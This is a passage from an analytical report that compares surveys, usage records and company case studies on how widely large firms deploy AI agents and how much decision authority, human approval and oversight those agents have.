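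That 40.7 per cent is almost the same as McKinsey's 40, though it measures something much easier to achieve, since a business counts as an AI user in the Census data if one employee drafts a letter with a chatbot. Part of the explanation is that a company with $1 billion in revenue is usually far bigger than one with 250 employees. The Census study *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 50 to 60 per cent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance, where AI use is concentrated, used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. A few months later, 73 per cent of McKinsey's respondents at large companies reported using agents, which are only one kind of AI use. AI use grew in the meantime, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. McKinsey's respondents may well work for companies that are ahead of the typical large firm in adopting AI, or Census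 respondents may not know about all the AI their colleagues use.

Adoption figures also depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed this to "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Measured adoption rose from about 10 to about 18 per cent, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). A company that used AI only for its advertising could be counted as an adopter under the new wording but not the old.

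Estimates also depend on whether they count firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18 per cent of firms used AI, but that these firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the Census result of 18 per cent with a survey in which about 41 per cent of individuals reported using generative AI for work. Some of that gap arises because large firms employ more people and are more likely to use AI. Some of it may come from employees who use a chatbot that their employer did not buy.

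Economists at several central banks and universities, including the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in Britain, Germany, the United States and Australia. Their paper, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), found that 69 per cent of firms actively used AI. This figure combines the four countries and also covers all AI, not just agents. It is far above the Census result from about the same time, which again shows how much survey results depend on the sample, the question and who answers.

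### A stricter test of what counts as an agent

Sinequa's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* surveyed 740 senior leaders in March 2026, all at companies with at least 5,000 employees and $1 billion in revenue. Of these leaders, 64 per cent were in North America and the rest were in Europe. Sinequa belongs to the software group ChapsVision, which sells agentic AI. It reports that 51 per cent of respondents had agents in live production, but that only 24 per cent had anything that qualified as a true agent.

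The stricter test used a scale of six kinds of system, and respondents placed their most advanced deployment on it:

1. A chatbot that only gives information.
2. An AI "subject expert" that draws on a selected body of knowledge.
3. An assistant with broad knowledge of the company.
4. AI inside a workflow that follows prescribed paths.
5. A true agent that carries out tasks autonomously.
6. Several agents working together.

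Sinequa counted only the top two kinds, and 29 per cent of respondents chose one of them. It then removed companies that were still investigating or piloting, which left 24 per cent (14 per cent with single agents and 10 per cent with multi-agent systems). Respondents had to describe their own systems more specifically, which probably reduces confusion about the word "agent". But nobody inspected the software, so the test cannot catch a respondent who misjudges the system.

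The report also labels its figures inconsistently. Its chart of companies' progress shows 25 per cent in initial production, 36 per cent scaling and 15 per cent mature. The chart labels the total, 76 per cent, as in production, but the text gives 51 per cent, which counts only scaling and mature companies. Elsewhere the text uses the 76 per cent figure for scaling and mature companies.

Sinequa's figure of 24 per cent with true agents, like its 51 per cent, seems to cover only companies that called themselves scaling or mature and to leave out those in initial production. Of the scaling or mature companies, 46 per cent had true agents, and 46 per cent of 51 is 23.5, which rounds to 24. The same rate across the 76 per cent that claimed any kind of production would give 35 per cent, but only 29 per cent of the whole sample had true agents at any stage. If so, between 24 and 29 per cent of the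 sample had true agents in production, compared with the 76 per cent that claimed production. The stricter definition would then have removed more than half of the claimed adopters, and perhaps two-thirds.

Sinequa sells agents, so it would benefit if buyers concluded from this result that its rivals' products are relabelled chatbots and that much of the market is still open. But the finding is plausible, because the respondents disagreed about what an agent is. When Sinequa asked what a system must be able to do to count as agentic, 55 per cent chose pursuing a goal autonomously, the most popular answer, and only 42 per cent chose taking actions in external systems.

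### The surveys side by side

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 595 people at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, worldwide | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| KPMG, third quarter of 2026 | Leaders at large US companies | "Building, testing, or deploying" agents | 62% |
| Sinequa, before the test | 740 leaders at companies with 5,000 or more employees | Agents in production, by the respondent's own idea of an agent | 51% |
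| Sinequa, after the test | The same | Most advanced system is a true agent or several agents, beyond the pilot stage | 24% |
| Census data, from Willison | US businesses with 250 or more employees | Any AI in the past two weeks | 40.7% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | Active use of any AI | 69% |

The choice between "using" and "scaling" alone could account for much of the disagreement. Of the same McKinsey respondents, 73 per cent reported using agents and 40 per cent reported scaling them. The gap between surveys can be even larger for single functions. IT ranks first in both surveys, but at 12 per cent in McKinsey's and 78 per cent in Sinequa's. McKinsey's figure covers companies of every size that are scaling agents in IT. Sinequa asked large companies where they were running "AI agents or agentic AI", and many of those systems would presumably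 have failed Sinequa's own test.

These figures cannot be converted into one another because they differ in several respects at once. Comparing results from the same survey over time is safer, provided that the questions stay the same. The rise from 27 to 40 per cent in McKinsey's survey is better evidence of growth than any comparison between McKinsey's figures and KPMG's.

### What production records could measure

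*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes measuring how much companies use AI from their software records rather than from people's impressions. These records can include how often people start the AI, how long each session lasts and whether the task succeeds. A company would compare them with a list of everyone who has access, because people who never try the tool don't appear in the records.

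Existing dashboards mostly count active users, and can set a low standard for activity. Young notes that Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts anyone who has taken at least one intentional action in the past 28 days. Young's method instead sorts users into five stages. The first three, which measure breadth, are having access to the tool, having tried it, and having used it in at least three different weeks. The last two measure depth and require activity in at least six weeks, with 12 or more turns in at least 60 per cent of sessions and success in at least 55 per cent of tasks. The highest stage also requires activity in 90 per cent of weeks since first use.

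Young tested the method on simulated staff, in groups of 167 people over 149 days. In two of the groups, at least 98 per cent of people became recurring users, so a count of active users could not distinguish the groups. The method correctly distinguished them, because 25 per cent of people in one group went on to the deeper stages and nobody in the other did. Young acknowledges that this is limited evidence, since the thresholds and the simulated groups were developed together. Nobody has yet shown that the thresholds identify deep use in a real company.

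The method also fails for agents that start work without a person. Suppose an accounts team launches an invoice agent 4,000 times a month, and the company then sets it to start whenever an invoice arrives. Launches by people fall to zero, just as they would if the team had stopped using the agent. Young accepts this limit and suggests measuring such cases by how an organisation hands over a process instead of how its staff use a tool.

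For invoices, the obvious measure is the share of cases that the agent completes without a person's prior approval. The payment system would have to record who or what authorised each payment, which is easier if every agent has its own login, as IMDA recommends. The company could then count the payments the agent made alone, those a clerk approved and those the agent escalated, and total the money in each group. Executives answering a survey could not supply these figures from memory. But companies define a "case" in different ways and seldom publish their counts, so surveys are still needed to measure how many companies have agents.

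### Breadth without depth

The surveys show that agents have spread widely among the largest companies. Most of the large companies McKinsey surveyed had at least begun to experiment with agents by mid-2026, and about one large company in four had an agent in production by Sinequa's stricter test. It is reasonable to estimate that 40 per cent of large companies have moved beyond trials, but this could be too high if AI enthusiasts were more willing to answer or if respondents counted assistive tools as agents.

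These adoption figures reveal little about how heavily companies use agents, because none of them measures how many cases the agents handle. McKinsey's published results give no number of cases, users or decisions for "scaling", so a company whose agent pays 500 invoices a year and one whose agent pays 900,000 could both report that they are scaling agents in finance. Use can be widespread but very light. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of executives regularly use AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

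None of the definitions requires an agent to have the authority to make decisions. McKinsey's is based on what a system is capable of, so a company can truthfully report using agents even if its agent needs a clerk's approval for every payment.

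## How much do companies let agents decide alone?

Companies that use agents seem to let them act alone mostly in narrow, low-risk matters, but surveys disagree widely. In a poll published in November 2026, more than half of managers said their AI could act without routine review. In a survey from May 2026, none of the 60 companies gave agents full freedom. Much of the disagreement comes from how the questions were worded and what jobs the respondents held. Usage records depend less on what managers believe, but the most detailed ones cover mainly programmers.

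### What the surveys counted

The higher figure comes from a poll by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the share of managers who said their team's systems either acted within defined rules without routine review or finished whole processes with no human approval. That share was 59 per cent for conversational AI and virtual agents, 56 per cent each for predictive analytics, robotic process automation and language processing, and 54 per cent for standalone tools that write text or code.

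Those two answers describe very different permissions. Software that sorts incoming invoices by supplier acts within rules without routine review, while software that pays the invoices finishes a process without approval. The published figures add the two together. They also include a lot of older automation, so even the 59 per cent does not show how many companies have given agents the authority to make decisions.

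The five results are also suspiciously similar. Robotic process automation usually runs without anyone approving each step, whereas a text generator's draft normally goes to the person who asked for it. Robotic process automation should therefore score far higher, but the gap is only 2 points. Many managers may have given a general impression of their team's AI.

Avanade, an IT consulting firm, sponsored the poll, which Gadgets Magazine's *79 PERCENT OF APAC FIRMS SAY AI SPENDING IS TOO INCREMENTAL* (2026) identifies as the firm's "AI Reality Report". Avanade's chief executive comments on the findings in Pogorelec's article. The firm has an interest in the subject because it can sell its services both to companies that fear falling behind and to those that fear losing control. That does not make the numbers wrong, and some are unflattering to the industry. For example, only 17 per cent of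 respondents in the Asia-Pacific region said they had fundamentally reshaped how their teams work around AI.

PYMNTS, a publisher of news and research on payments, asked how much access companies give agents. In its *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale company, 90 per cent of retailers and 85 per cent of construction companies limited agents to look-up access, which lets an agent retrieve information but not act on it. Another 5 per cent of retailers let agents act with human approval, and the remaining 15 per cent of construction companies gave agents no access.

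The wholesalers gave AI almost no authority to make decisions, but they used it for 35 of the 75 tasks in the survey, including drafting contracts and detecting security threats. They were also the most likely to name semi-autonomous AI as their goal for the next five years.

However, PYMNTS surveyed only 60 senior technology executives, all at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. If they were spread evenly over the three industries, each industry had 20 respondents, and the 5 per cent of retailers was a single company. The survey found no fully autonomous agents, but some companies outside the sample may have them. If 5 per cent of all such companies did, a random sample of 60 would still miss every one about 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). PYMNTS also alternates between what companies do and what they "would" allow, so some answers may describe what a company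 would let agents do if it had them.

Gartner (2025) set the strictest standard, asking 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025 about "fully autonomous" agents, which it defined as goal-driven tools that do not require human oversight. Only 15 per cent were considering, piloting or deploying them, while 75 per cent were piloting, deploying or had already deployed agents of some form. Only 13 per cent strongly agreed that they had the right governance in place for agents. The survey is now a year and a half old, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a description of companies today.

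One company could fit all three results. Suppose the manufacturer that ordered the filters lets its agent pay matching invoices of up to €1,000 without approval, requires a clerk's approval for larger ones, and has an auditor check a sample every month.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share | Would the manufacturer count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanson Bourne, reported November 2026 | 3,600 business decision-makers | AI that acts within rules without routine review, or finishes processes without approval | 54–59% | Yes |
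| PYMNTS, May 2026 | 60 technology executives | Agents with full freedom to act | 0% | No, because of the €1,000 limit |
| Gartner, mid-2025 | 360 managers of business software | Considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight | 15% | No, because of the auditor |

The agent has the authority to decide on small invoices, but it counts as having that authority only under the loosest question. Almost no agents qualify under the stricter questions because those cover only agents without limits, and a sensible company would set limits even on an agent it trusted.

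EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) uses "autonomous AI" in an even more ambitious sense, to mean systems that can perform any intellectual task at or above human level. Like McKinsey's definition of an agent, this describes what a system can do rather than what it is allowed to do.

### Who answers for the company

The answer also depends on which executives are surveyed. In a survey of 60 chief product officers at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, PYMNTS Intelligence's *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Sandbox* (2026) found that the share refusing to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3 per cent (59 of 60) in August 2025 to 63.3 per cent (38 of 60) in November.

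Technology companies were the most willing to give agents access. Almost 54 per cent would grant some access, and 31 per cent would grant full access, meaning broad authority to act across the business. The published percentages fit a sample of 13 technology companies, 16 service companies and 31 makers or sellers of goods, so the 31 per cent willing to grant full access would be four companies. By subtraction, about 7 of the 31 goods companies were open to some autonomy.

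Six months later, almost none of the technology executives that PYMNTS surveyed at wholesalers, retailers and construction companies let agents act. The difference in respondents is a more likely explanation than growing caution in those industries. A product chief can be enthusiastic about an agent while the technology chief, who is responsible for security, only lets it read records. In November 2025, 37 per cent of the product chiefs were open to granting agents autonomy, but only 12 per cent said their companies were fully using agents.

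Employees outside management may be warier. TeamViewer, which sells software for remote IT support, found that 61 per cent of its respondents preferred AI to take no independent action. Another 35 per cent were ready for it to act more autonomously on their behalf, but 71 per cent of that group were comfortable with this only for defined tasks. Employees may still have to work with agents that have more authority than they would prefer.

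Executives can also underestimate how much their companies' AI does. EY found that 52 per cent of AI initiatives within departments at technology companies were running without formal approval or oversight. Among respondents to the Vanson Bourne poll who had deployed AI quickly, 25 per cent reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions, and 37 per cent of all respondents said AI had made it unclear who owned a decision. An executive can truthfully say that company policy limits agents to looking up data while a sales team has connected one to the customer database and let it change records. Self-reports can therefore overstate or understate what agents do, and the published results do not show which error is larger.

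### Changes to live systems

A more specific question produces a more useful answer. In August 2026 the technology publication VentureBeat asked 140 readers and panel members whether their organisations let agents put changes to code or systems into production on the strength of automated tests alone, without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 16 per cent did not deploy autonomous agents at all. Among the rest, roughly 118 respondents, the answers were:

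- 32 per cent already allowed it for specific low-risk agents or changes.
- 24 per cent were building systems to permit it within a year.
- 42 per cent expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future.

This measures decision authority almost directly, though the permission is partial. A company in the 32 per cent might let an agent correct a spelling mistake on a web page while an engineer still reviews every change to the billing system.

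The share expecting to keep human review had been only 20 per cent in July. The share that allowed unreviewed changes or was building towards them fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August. Plumb considers whether a change in respondents could explain this fall, since 53 per cent of the August sample had the final say on buying AI, compared with 44 per cent in July. But the share also fell among those buyers, from 88 to 61 per cent.

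That check rules out only one difference between the two groups. VentureBeat surveyed different volunteers each month. The share using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31 to 59 per cent between July and August. Companies seldom adopt software that quickly, so the August respondents probably worked for different kinds of companies, which makes the comparison look doubtful. Plumb describes the rise in human review as statistically significant, but significance tests can't correct for a change in who volunteers.

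The August figures are also imprecise on their own. With about 118 respondents, the 42 per cent would have a margin of error of plus or minus 9 percentage points even if the sample were random. The respondents were readers of a technology publication, not a random sample of companies.

A second survey shows a similar fall in confidence. ITWeb's *Argility, Smollan reveal why there is a growing AI confidence gap* (2026), an article issued by a technology supplier, cites a quarterly report by the software company JumpCloud. The share of IT leaders who called their AI deployments mature fell from 40 to 23 per cent in about six months. Doubts about maturity might lead a company to withdraw an agent's permissions, but they do not mean it has done so. VentureBeat's respondents had another reason for caution, as 61 per cent of those whose organisations test AI before release had seen an agent or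 other language-model feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers.

The two surveys are weak evidence that companies have taken authority back from agents, but they are better evidence against the steady quarterly increase that the rise among product chiefs in late 2025 might suggest.

### Limits inside deployed systems

The people who build agents should know more precisely than executives what the agents are allowed to do. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners online between April and November 2025. The main results cover only the 86 of 306 survey responses that described systems in production or on trial with real users.

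In 68 per cent of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47 per cent it took fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered this question, so the 68 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The number of steps before a person intervenes is a better guide to supervision than a plain count of steps.

Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed imposed these limits by using workflows with a predefined structure. One such system helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent uses its own judgement within each stage but cannot change the stages or their order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated test environment, with strict checks before anything left it.

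Teams also limited their agents' access. One agent that investigates faults in live software could read the systems but not change them, so it wrote bug reports for engineers to review. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the user it was working for. Products for outside customers had particularly tight controls, such as requiring human approval at critical steps. Several teams had first deployed agents to their own employees, where mistakes did less harm and an expert was available to help.

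Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and events at the University of California, Berkeley, and describe their sample as the leading edge of practice. Ordinary companies were therefore probably more cautious in 2025, or had no agents at all.

The models have changed a great deal since then. Ten of the interviewed teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3 as the models they used, and Anthropic had released two newer versions of Opus by February 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude has since worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A ten-step limit that made sense for a 2025 model could be needlessly tight for a current one.

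Better models do not remove every reason for the limits. Software can check each line of a formal proof, but the insurance team learned of mistakes only through delayed approvals and financial losses. Some teams also kept runs short to get faster responses or because the agent's plans varied between runs. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design choice, but their data cover only a single period and can't test that prediction.

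### Approving less and interrupting more

Usage records show what people permit agents to do at work, whatever the company's policy. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy examined how users supervise Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action. Users can switch to automatic approval, which changes their role from human in the loop to human on the loop.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, although some of it may come from users who never liked the default setting and eventually changed it.

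The heaviest users may also have been different from the start. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Many people who tried the tool and distrusted it would have stopped using it long before reaching that total. The increase therefore reflects both changes in people's behaviour and changes in who was still using the tool.

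Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of uninterrupted work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Users who let the agent run have to interrupt it when it goes wrong, which they have little reason to do if they approve every action. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign that experienced users are still supervising the agent, but in a different way.

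That is plausible, but not every interruption is a form of oversight. Users stepped in to supply missing context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and in 17 per cent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, on which the agent needs more help. Also, people do not necessarily check requests carefully when they approve them manually. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission requests, but this figure alone does not show how closely people read them, since a high rate would be reasonable if most requests were harmless.

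Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35 per cent were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and only 11 per cent were to request approval or confirmation. Much of people's influence on its work therefore depends on whether it recognises that a choice matters. The records do not show how often it failed to ask when it should have.

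### What nearly a million actions show

The nearly one million tool calls that Claude scored for autonomy and risk came from software built by Anthropic's customers, so they cover more than programming. Claude also assessed from the surrounding text how each call was supervised. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

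The 73 per cent is an upper limit, so at least 27 per cent of tool calls had no visible human involvement. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, they were nearly always right when they reported no human involvement, but Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, it could mistake a customer's message for supervision when the agent was only sorting it. Involvement is also broader than approval, so people probably authorised well below 73 per cent of actions beforehand.

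People were less involved in more complex tasks. They had some part in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

Agents could regularly make final decisions even though only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls in this sample were irreversible, because most of an agent's calls are preparation. If an agent handled each case by making 124 calls to read records and then one irreversible payment, only 0.8 per cent of its calls would be irreversible, but every case would end with an irreversible action. Even at 0.8 per cent, the sample includes about 8,000 irreversible actions.

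The sample also covers only one provider. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, while finance, sales and customer service each make up a few per cent at most. Long coding tasks count for more than short business ones because they produce more calls. Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's employee reviews the result later, or whether a financial trade was real or part of a test. The records therefore don't show what share of a company's invoices or refunds agents decide.

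### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. Part of the evidence is that Claude Code's longest runs grew steadily longer. If better models had been the only cause, run length should have jumped with each release. The steady growth suggests that people were gradually using more of the ability the models already had.

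From August to December 2025, Claude Code doubled its success rate on the hardest tasks Anthropic's own employees gave it, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Both changes could have come from better models or from users learning to write clearer instructions.

Anthropic notes that Claude Code's runs are much shorter than METR's estimate of nearly five hours for the tasks a Claude model can complete. It says the two are not directly comparable, and METR's tests had no human interaction or real consequences.

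A bigger problem with the idea is that METR's estimate is based on a 50 per cent success rate. That rate is useful for comparing models, but no accounts department would let an agent pay invoices if half the payments were wrong. Unused autonomy is an overhang only if the agent could have used it reliably enough, and how reliable it must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The overhang may be large for draft code that a programmer can test in a minute, but a company might already be giving an agent all the authority it should have over payments to suppliers.

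Anthropic sells these agents and earns more when customers delegate more, which is a reason to want stronger evidence. The gap may also have changed since early 2026. It is probably smaller at Anthropic itself, where interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees in August, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

### Delegation in the Economic Index

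Anthropic's regular Economic Index reports cover a longer period. They classify samples of conversations with Claude by how people work with it. The reports count use as automated when a person gives Claude a task with little further input, and as augmented when the person learns from Claude, improves a piece of work with it over several exchanges, or has it check something. The most hands-off kind of automated use is "directive", in which Claude completes a task with minimal discussion.

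Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in the *Anthropic Economic Index report* that directive use of the Claude.ai chat service had risen from 27 to 39 per cent in eight months. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that part of this rise had since reversed.

| Conversations on Claude.ai | Automated | Augmented | Directive (part of automated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
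| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory that lasts between conversations, encouraged people to collaborate with Claude more. It still saw a trend towards automation, because the November figures were higher than those from the previous January. That is a fairly generous interpretation of only three readings, which move in both directions.

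The March report, which uses data from February 2026, found slightly more augmented use on Claude.ai. Anthropic also reported that automation "decreased sharply" in direct traffic from customers' software, where it had been dominant. Claude Code had grown to a large share of that traffic, and it splits a coding job into many small requests that the classifier labels separately. The drop may therefore be partly due to a change in the sample. Workflows for sales outreach and for automated trading at least doubled their shares of the traffic.

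In the same report, people who had joined Claude.ai at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to delegate by directive. In the Claude Code results, more experienced users were more likely to approve actions automatically. Both findings can hold because they measure different choices. A programmer can let an agent edit files without asking and still send the finished work back for changes. Experience could well make people less interested in approving each action and more demanding about the result.

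In its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) measured autonomy more directly by having a classifier rate how much Claude decided on its own in each conversation, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations and calculations scored low because the request largely determines the answer, while websites, games and presentations scored high because they require many choices.

Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than the chat service and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About a third of the difference arose because people used the products to make different things, and the rest because they delegated more of the same kind of task to Claude Code. For a blog post, the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

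Model choice explains only part of the gap. Claude Code users chose Opus, the most capable class of model in the comparison, in 54 per cent of sessions, compared with 10 per cent of conversations in chat and Cowork. But among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

This fits Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design choice. A chat window encourages users to reply after every answer, while a coding agent encourages them to do something else as it works. However, users chose their product rather than being assigned one, and someone who opens a coding tool to write a blog post may already prefer to delegate. The gap is also modest, at less than a tenth of the scale's range.

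The Index is good evidence of how much work people hand to Claude, but none of these measures captures how much authority it has to make decisions. For example, a request to translate a document counts as fully automated, even though the translation has no effect until somebody sends it.

### Partial authority

The surveys and usage records are more consistent than their headline figures suggest. A third of VentureBeat's respondents with agents allowed unreviewed changes, but only in low-risk cases. The teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues let agents make judgements within fixed stages or without being able to change live systems. In Anthropic's sample, at least a quarter of actions had no visible human involvement, but most came from agents with some kind of safeguard. Companies give agents authority over particular actions, so labelling most agents simply "autonomous" or "supervised"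 is too crude.

Probably between a third and a half of large companies with agents in production let them complete some actions without prior approval. The lower end of this estimate is based on VentureBeat's small sample and on changes to software, which are easier to test and reverse than most business decisions. The upper end allows for Vanson Bourne's higher figures, discounted because they include older automation. Probably only a few per cent of companies give agents broad authority with no later check.

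The usage records deserve more weight as evidence of what people do with agents, but less as evidence of what large companies permit. They do not depend on anyone's memory or on a definition of "autonomous", but a programmer's approval settings are weak evidence of a bank's rules for refunds.

The trend is harder to judge. Product chiefs became more willing to grant autonomy in late 2025, VentureBeat's respondents became less willing in the summer of 2026, and automated use of Claude.ai rose and then partly fell back. Even if the share of unapproved actions falls, their number could still rise. If a company cuts that share from 27 to 20 per cent while doubling its agents' work, the number of unapproved actions rises by almost half.

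## Which decisions have been handed over?

Companies have given AI the most authority over routine software changes, simple customer questions, consumer loans and straightforward insurance claims. In invoice processing and hiring, AI more often does the preparatory work and a person decides. Most of the detailed accounts come from the companies themselves, and independent measurements are rare.

### Software changes

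At Anthropic, Claude writes about 90 per cent of the code for Claude Code, and the team's rules allow some changes to go live without human approval. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a program, called a classifier, that sorts each proposed change by risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to certain parts of the code always need human approval.

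Every change also has to pass automated checks. Claude runs the tests on its own work, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context. More agents then look for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each reported bug is real, and an unresolved finding blocks the change. Anthropic's employees use the new version before customers do. If something breaks, engineers can switch the feature off or restore the earlier code.

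According to the company's own figures, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40 per cent. Engineers may still have had more mistakes to undo. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40 per cent, the team reverted 20 per cent more changes than before (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The revert rate also excludes mistakes that nobody noticed.

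The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. So the only person who looks at a change may be the one who asked Claude to write it, which is a weaker check than a colleague's review. Automated review has drawbacks too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change went through more than fifty rounds of automated review overnight.

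People keep more control over what to build than over how to build it. *An Introduction to Agent Engineering* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Anthropic analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, while the AI made about 80 per cent of the execution decisions. Anthropic had a model read the transcripts and classify the type of work, then compared those labels with software records. Such records can confirm that code changed, but not who made a decision.

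The split between the decisions agents make and those people keep probably reflects what the agents can do as well as what they are allowed to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals.

### Customer service and the Klarna case

Advisers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to spend 10 minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code. Now they type a prompt. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that AI tools reduced the time spent on each case by 64 per cent, a figure that appears to be the company's own. Advisers still decide who gets a discount, so the company saved a lot of time on this task without letting the AI make the decision.

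In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's models to handle refunds, returns, cancellations and disputes. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all customer-service chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna said this was equal to the work of 700 full-time employees.

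Those numbers work out to about 3,300 conversations a month for each of the 700, or one every three minutes of a normal working day. People who handle several chats at once could keep up that pace, but it suggests that many of the conversations were short and simple. Counting a conversation as handled also doesn't mean the problem was solved, since the customer may have given up or come back the next day.

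In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again. Siemiatkowski said that humans would provide a VIP service while AI answered the easy questions. According to Sacra, Klarna recruits some of these workers from among its own customers, who already know the product and can log in when demand rises. Klarna added flexible human support to its AI service rather than rebuilding its old customer-service department.

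The AI's workload kept growing after the change. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). The latest figure, from early 2026, is "more than 850", so there is no sign of further growth. These headcounts are Klarna's estimates of how many people it would otherwise have needed. They depend on how long Klarna assumes a person would take over each conversation, and they don't count dismissals.

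Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the trade publication Customer Experience Dive that Klarna was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". Customers had complained that its AI assistant gave generic answers and could not handle complicated questions, and Leggett said the company had lost employees with valuable knowledge. Klarna, however, reported no drop in customer satisfaction in early 2025, and later that year rated satisfaction with the assistant as "on-par" with human agents.

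Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose that nine chats in ten are simple, and that the assistant raises satisfaction by 2 points on those and lowers it by 18 points on the rest. The gains and losses would cancel out, leaving the average unchanged. Klarna also cites a net promoter score of 73 (the percentage of customers who would recommend the company minus the percentage who are unhappy with it), but that score covers the whole company, so it is poor evidence about the assistant. Complaints are also poor evidence of the assistant's average performance, because satisfied customers seldom write in.

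These figures don't show how many refunds the assistant granted on its own authority, or the largest sum it could give away. Klarna is now testing a second assistant, which works on the shopper's side. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* reports that a small group of users got access to it on 17 November 2026 for shopping, bookings and returns.

### Invoices and purchasing

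Uber has handed most of the typing in invoice processing over to AI, but employees still check the results. *Advancing Invoice Document Processing at Uber using GenAI* (2025) describes a system that reads suppliers' invoices and fills in the fields, which employees then compare with the original document on screen. Uber reports an overall accuracy of 90 per cent and a 70 per cent cut in average handling time. With an error rate of about one in ten, it would be reckless to let the system pay suppliers unchecked, though a misspelt street name matters much less than a wrong amount.

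Purchasing provides an older example of AI with real authority. Walmart has used a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate with small suppliers, many of whom had standard terms that no buyer had found time to discuss. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent of suppliers in a pilot, in an average of 11 days, and saved 1.5 per cent. Walmart's buyers set limits on the chatbot's offers of earlier payment or a longer contract in exchange for a discount.

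Some of the authors worked at Walmart, so this is partly the company's own account. The chatbot followed scripted exchanges and was much less flexible than a current agent. It could do the job because the buyers had already decided which trades were acceptable, and because a failed negotiation left the existing terms in place.

### Loans, card payments and insurance claims

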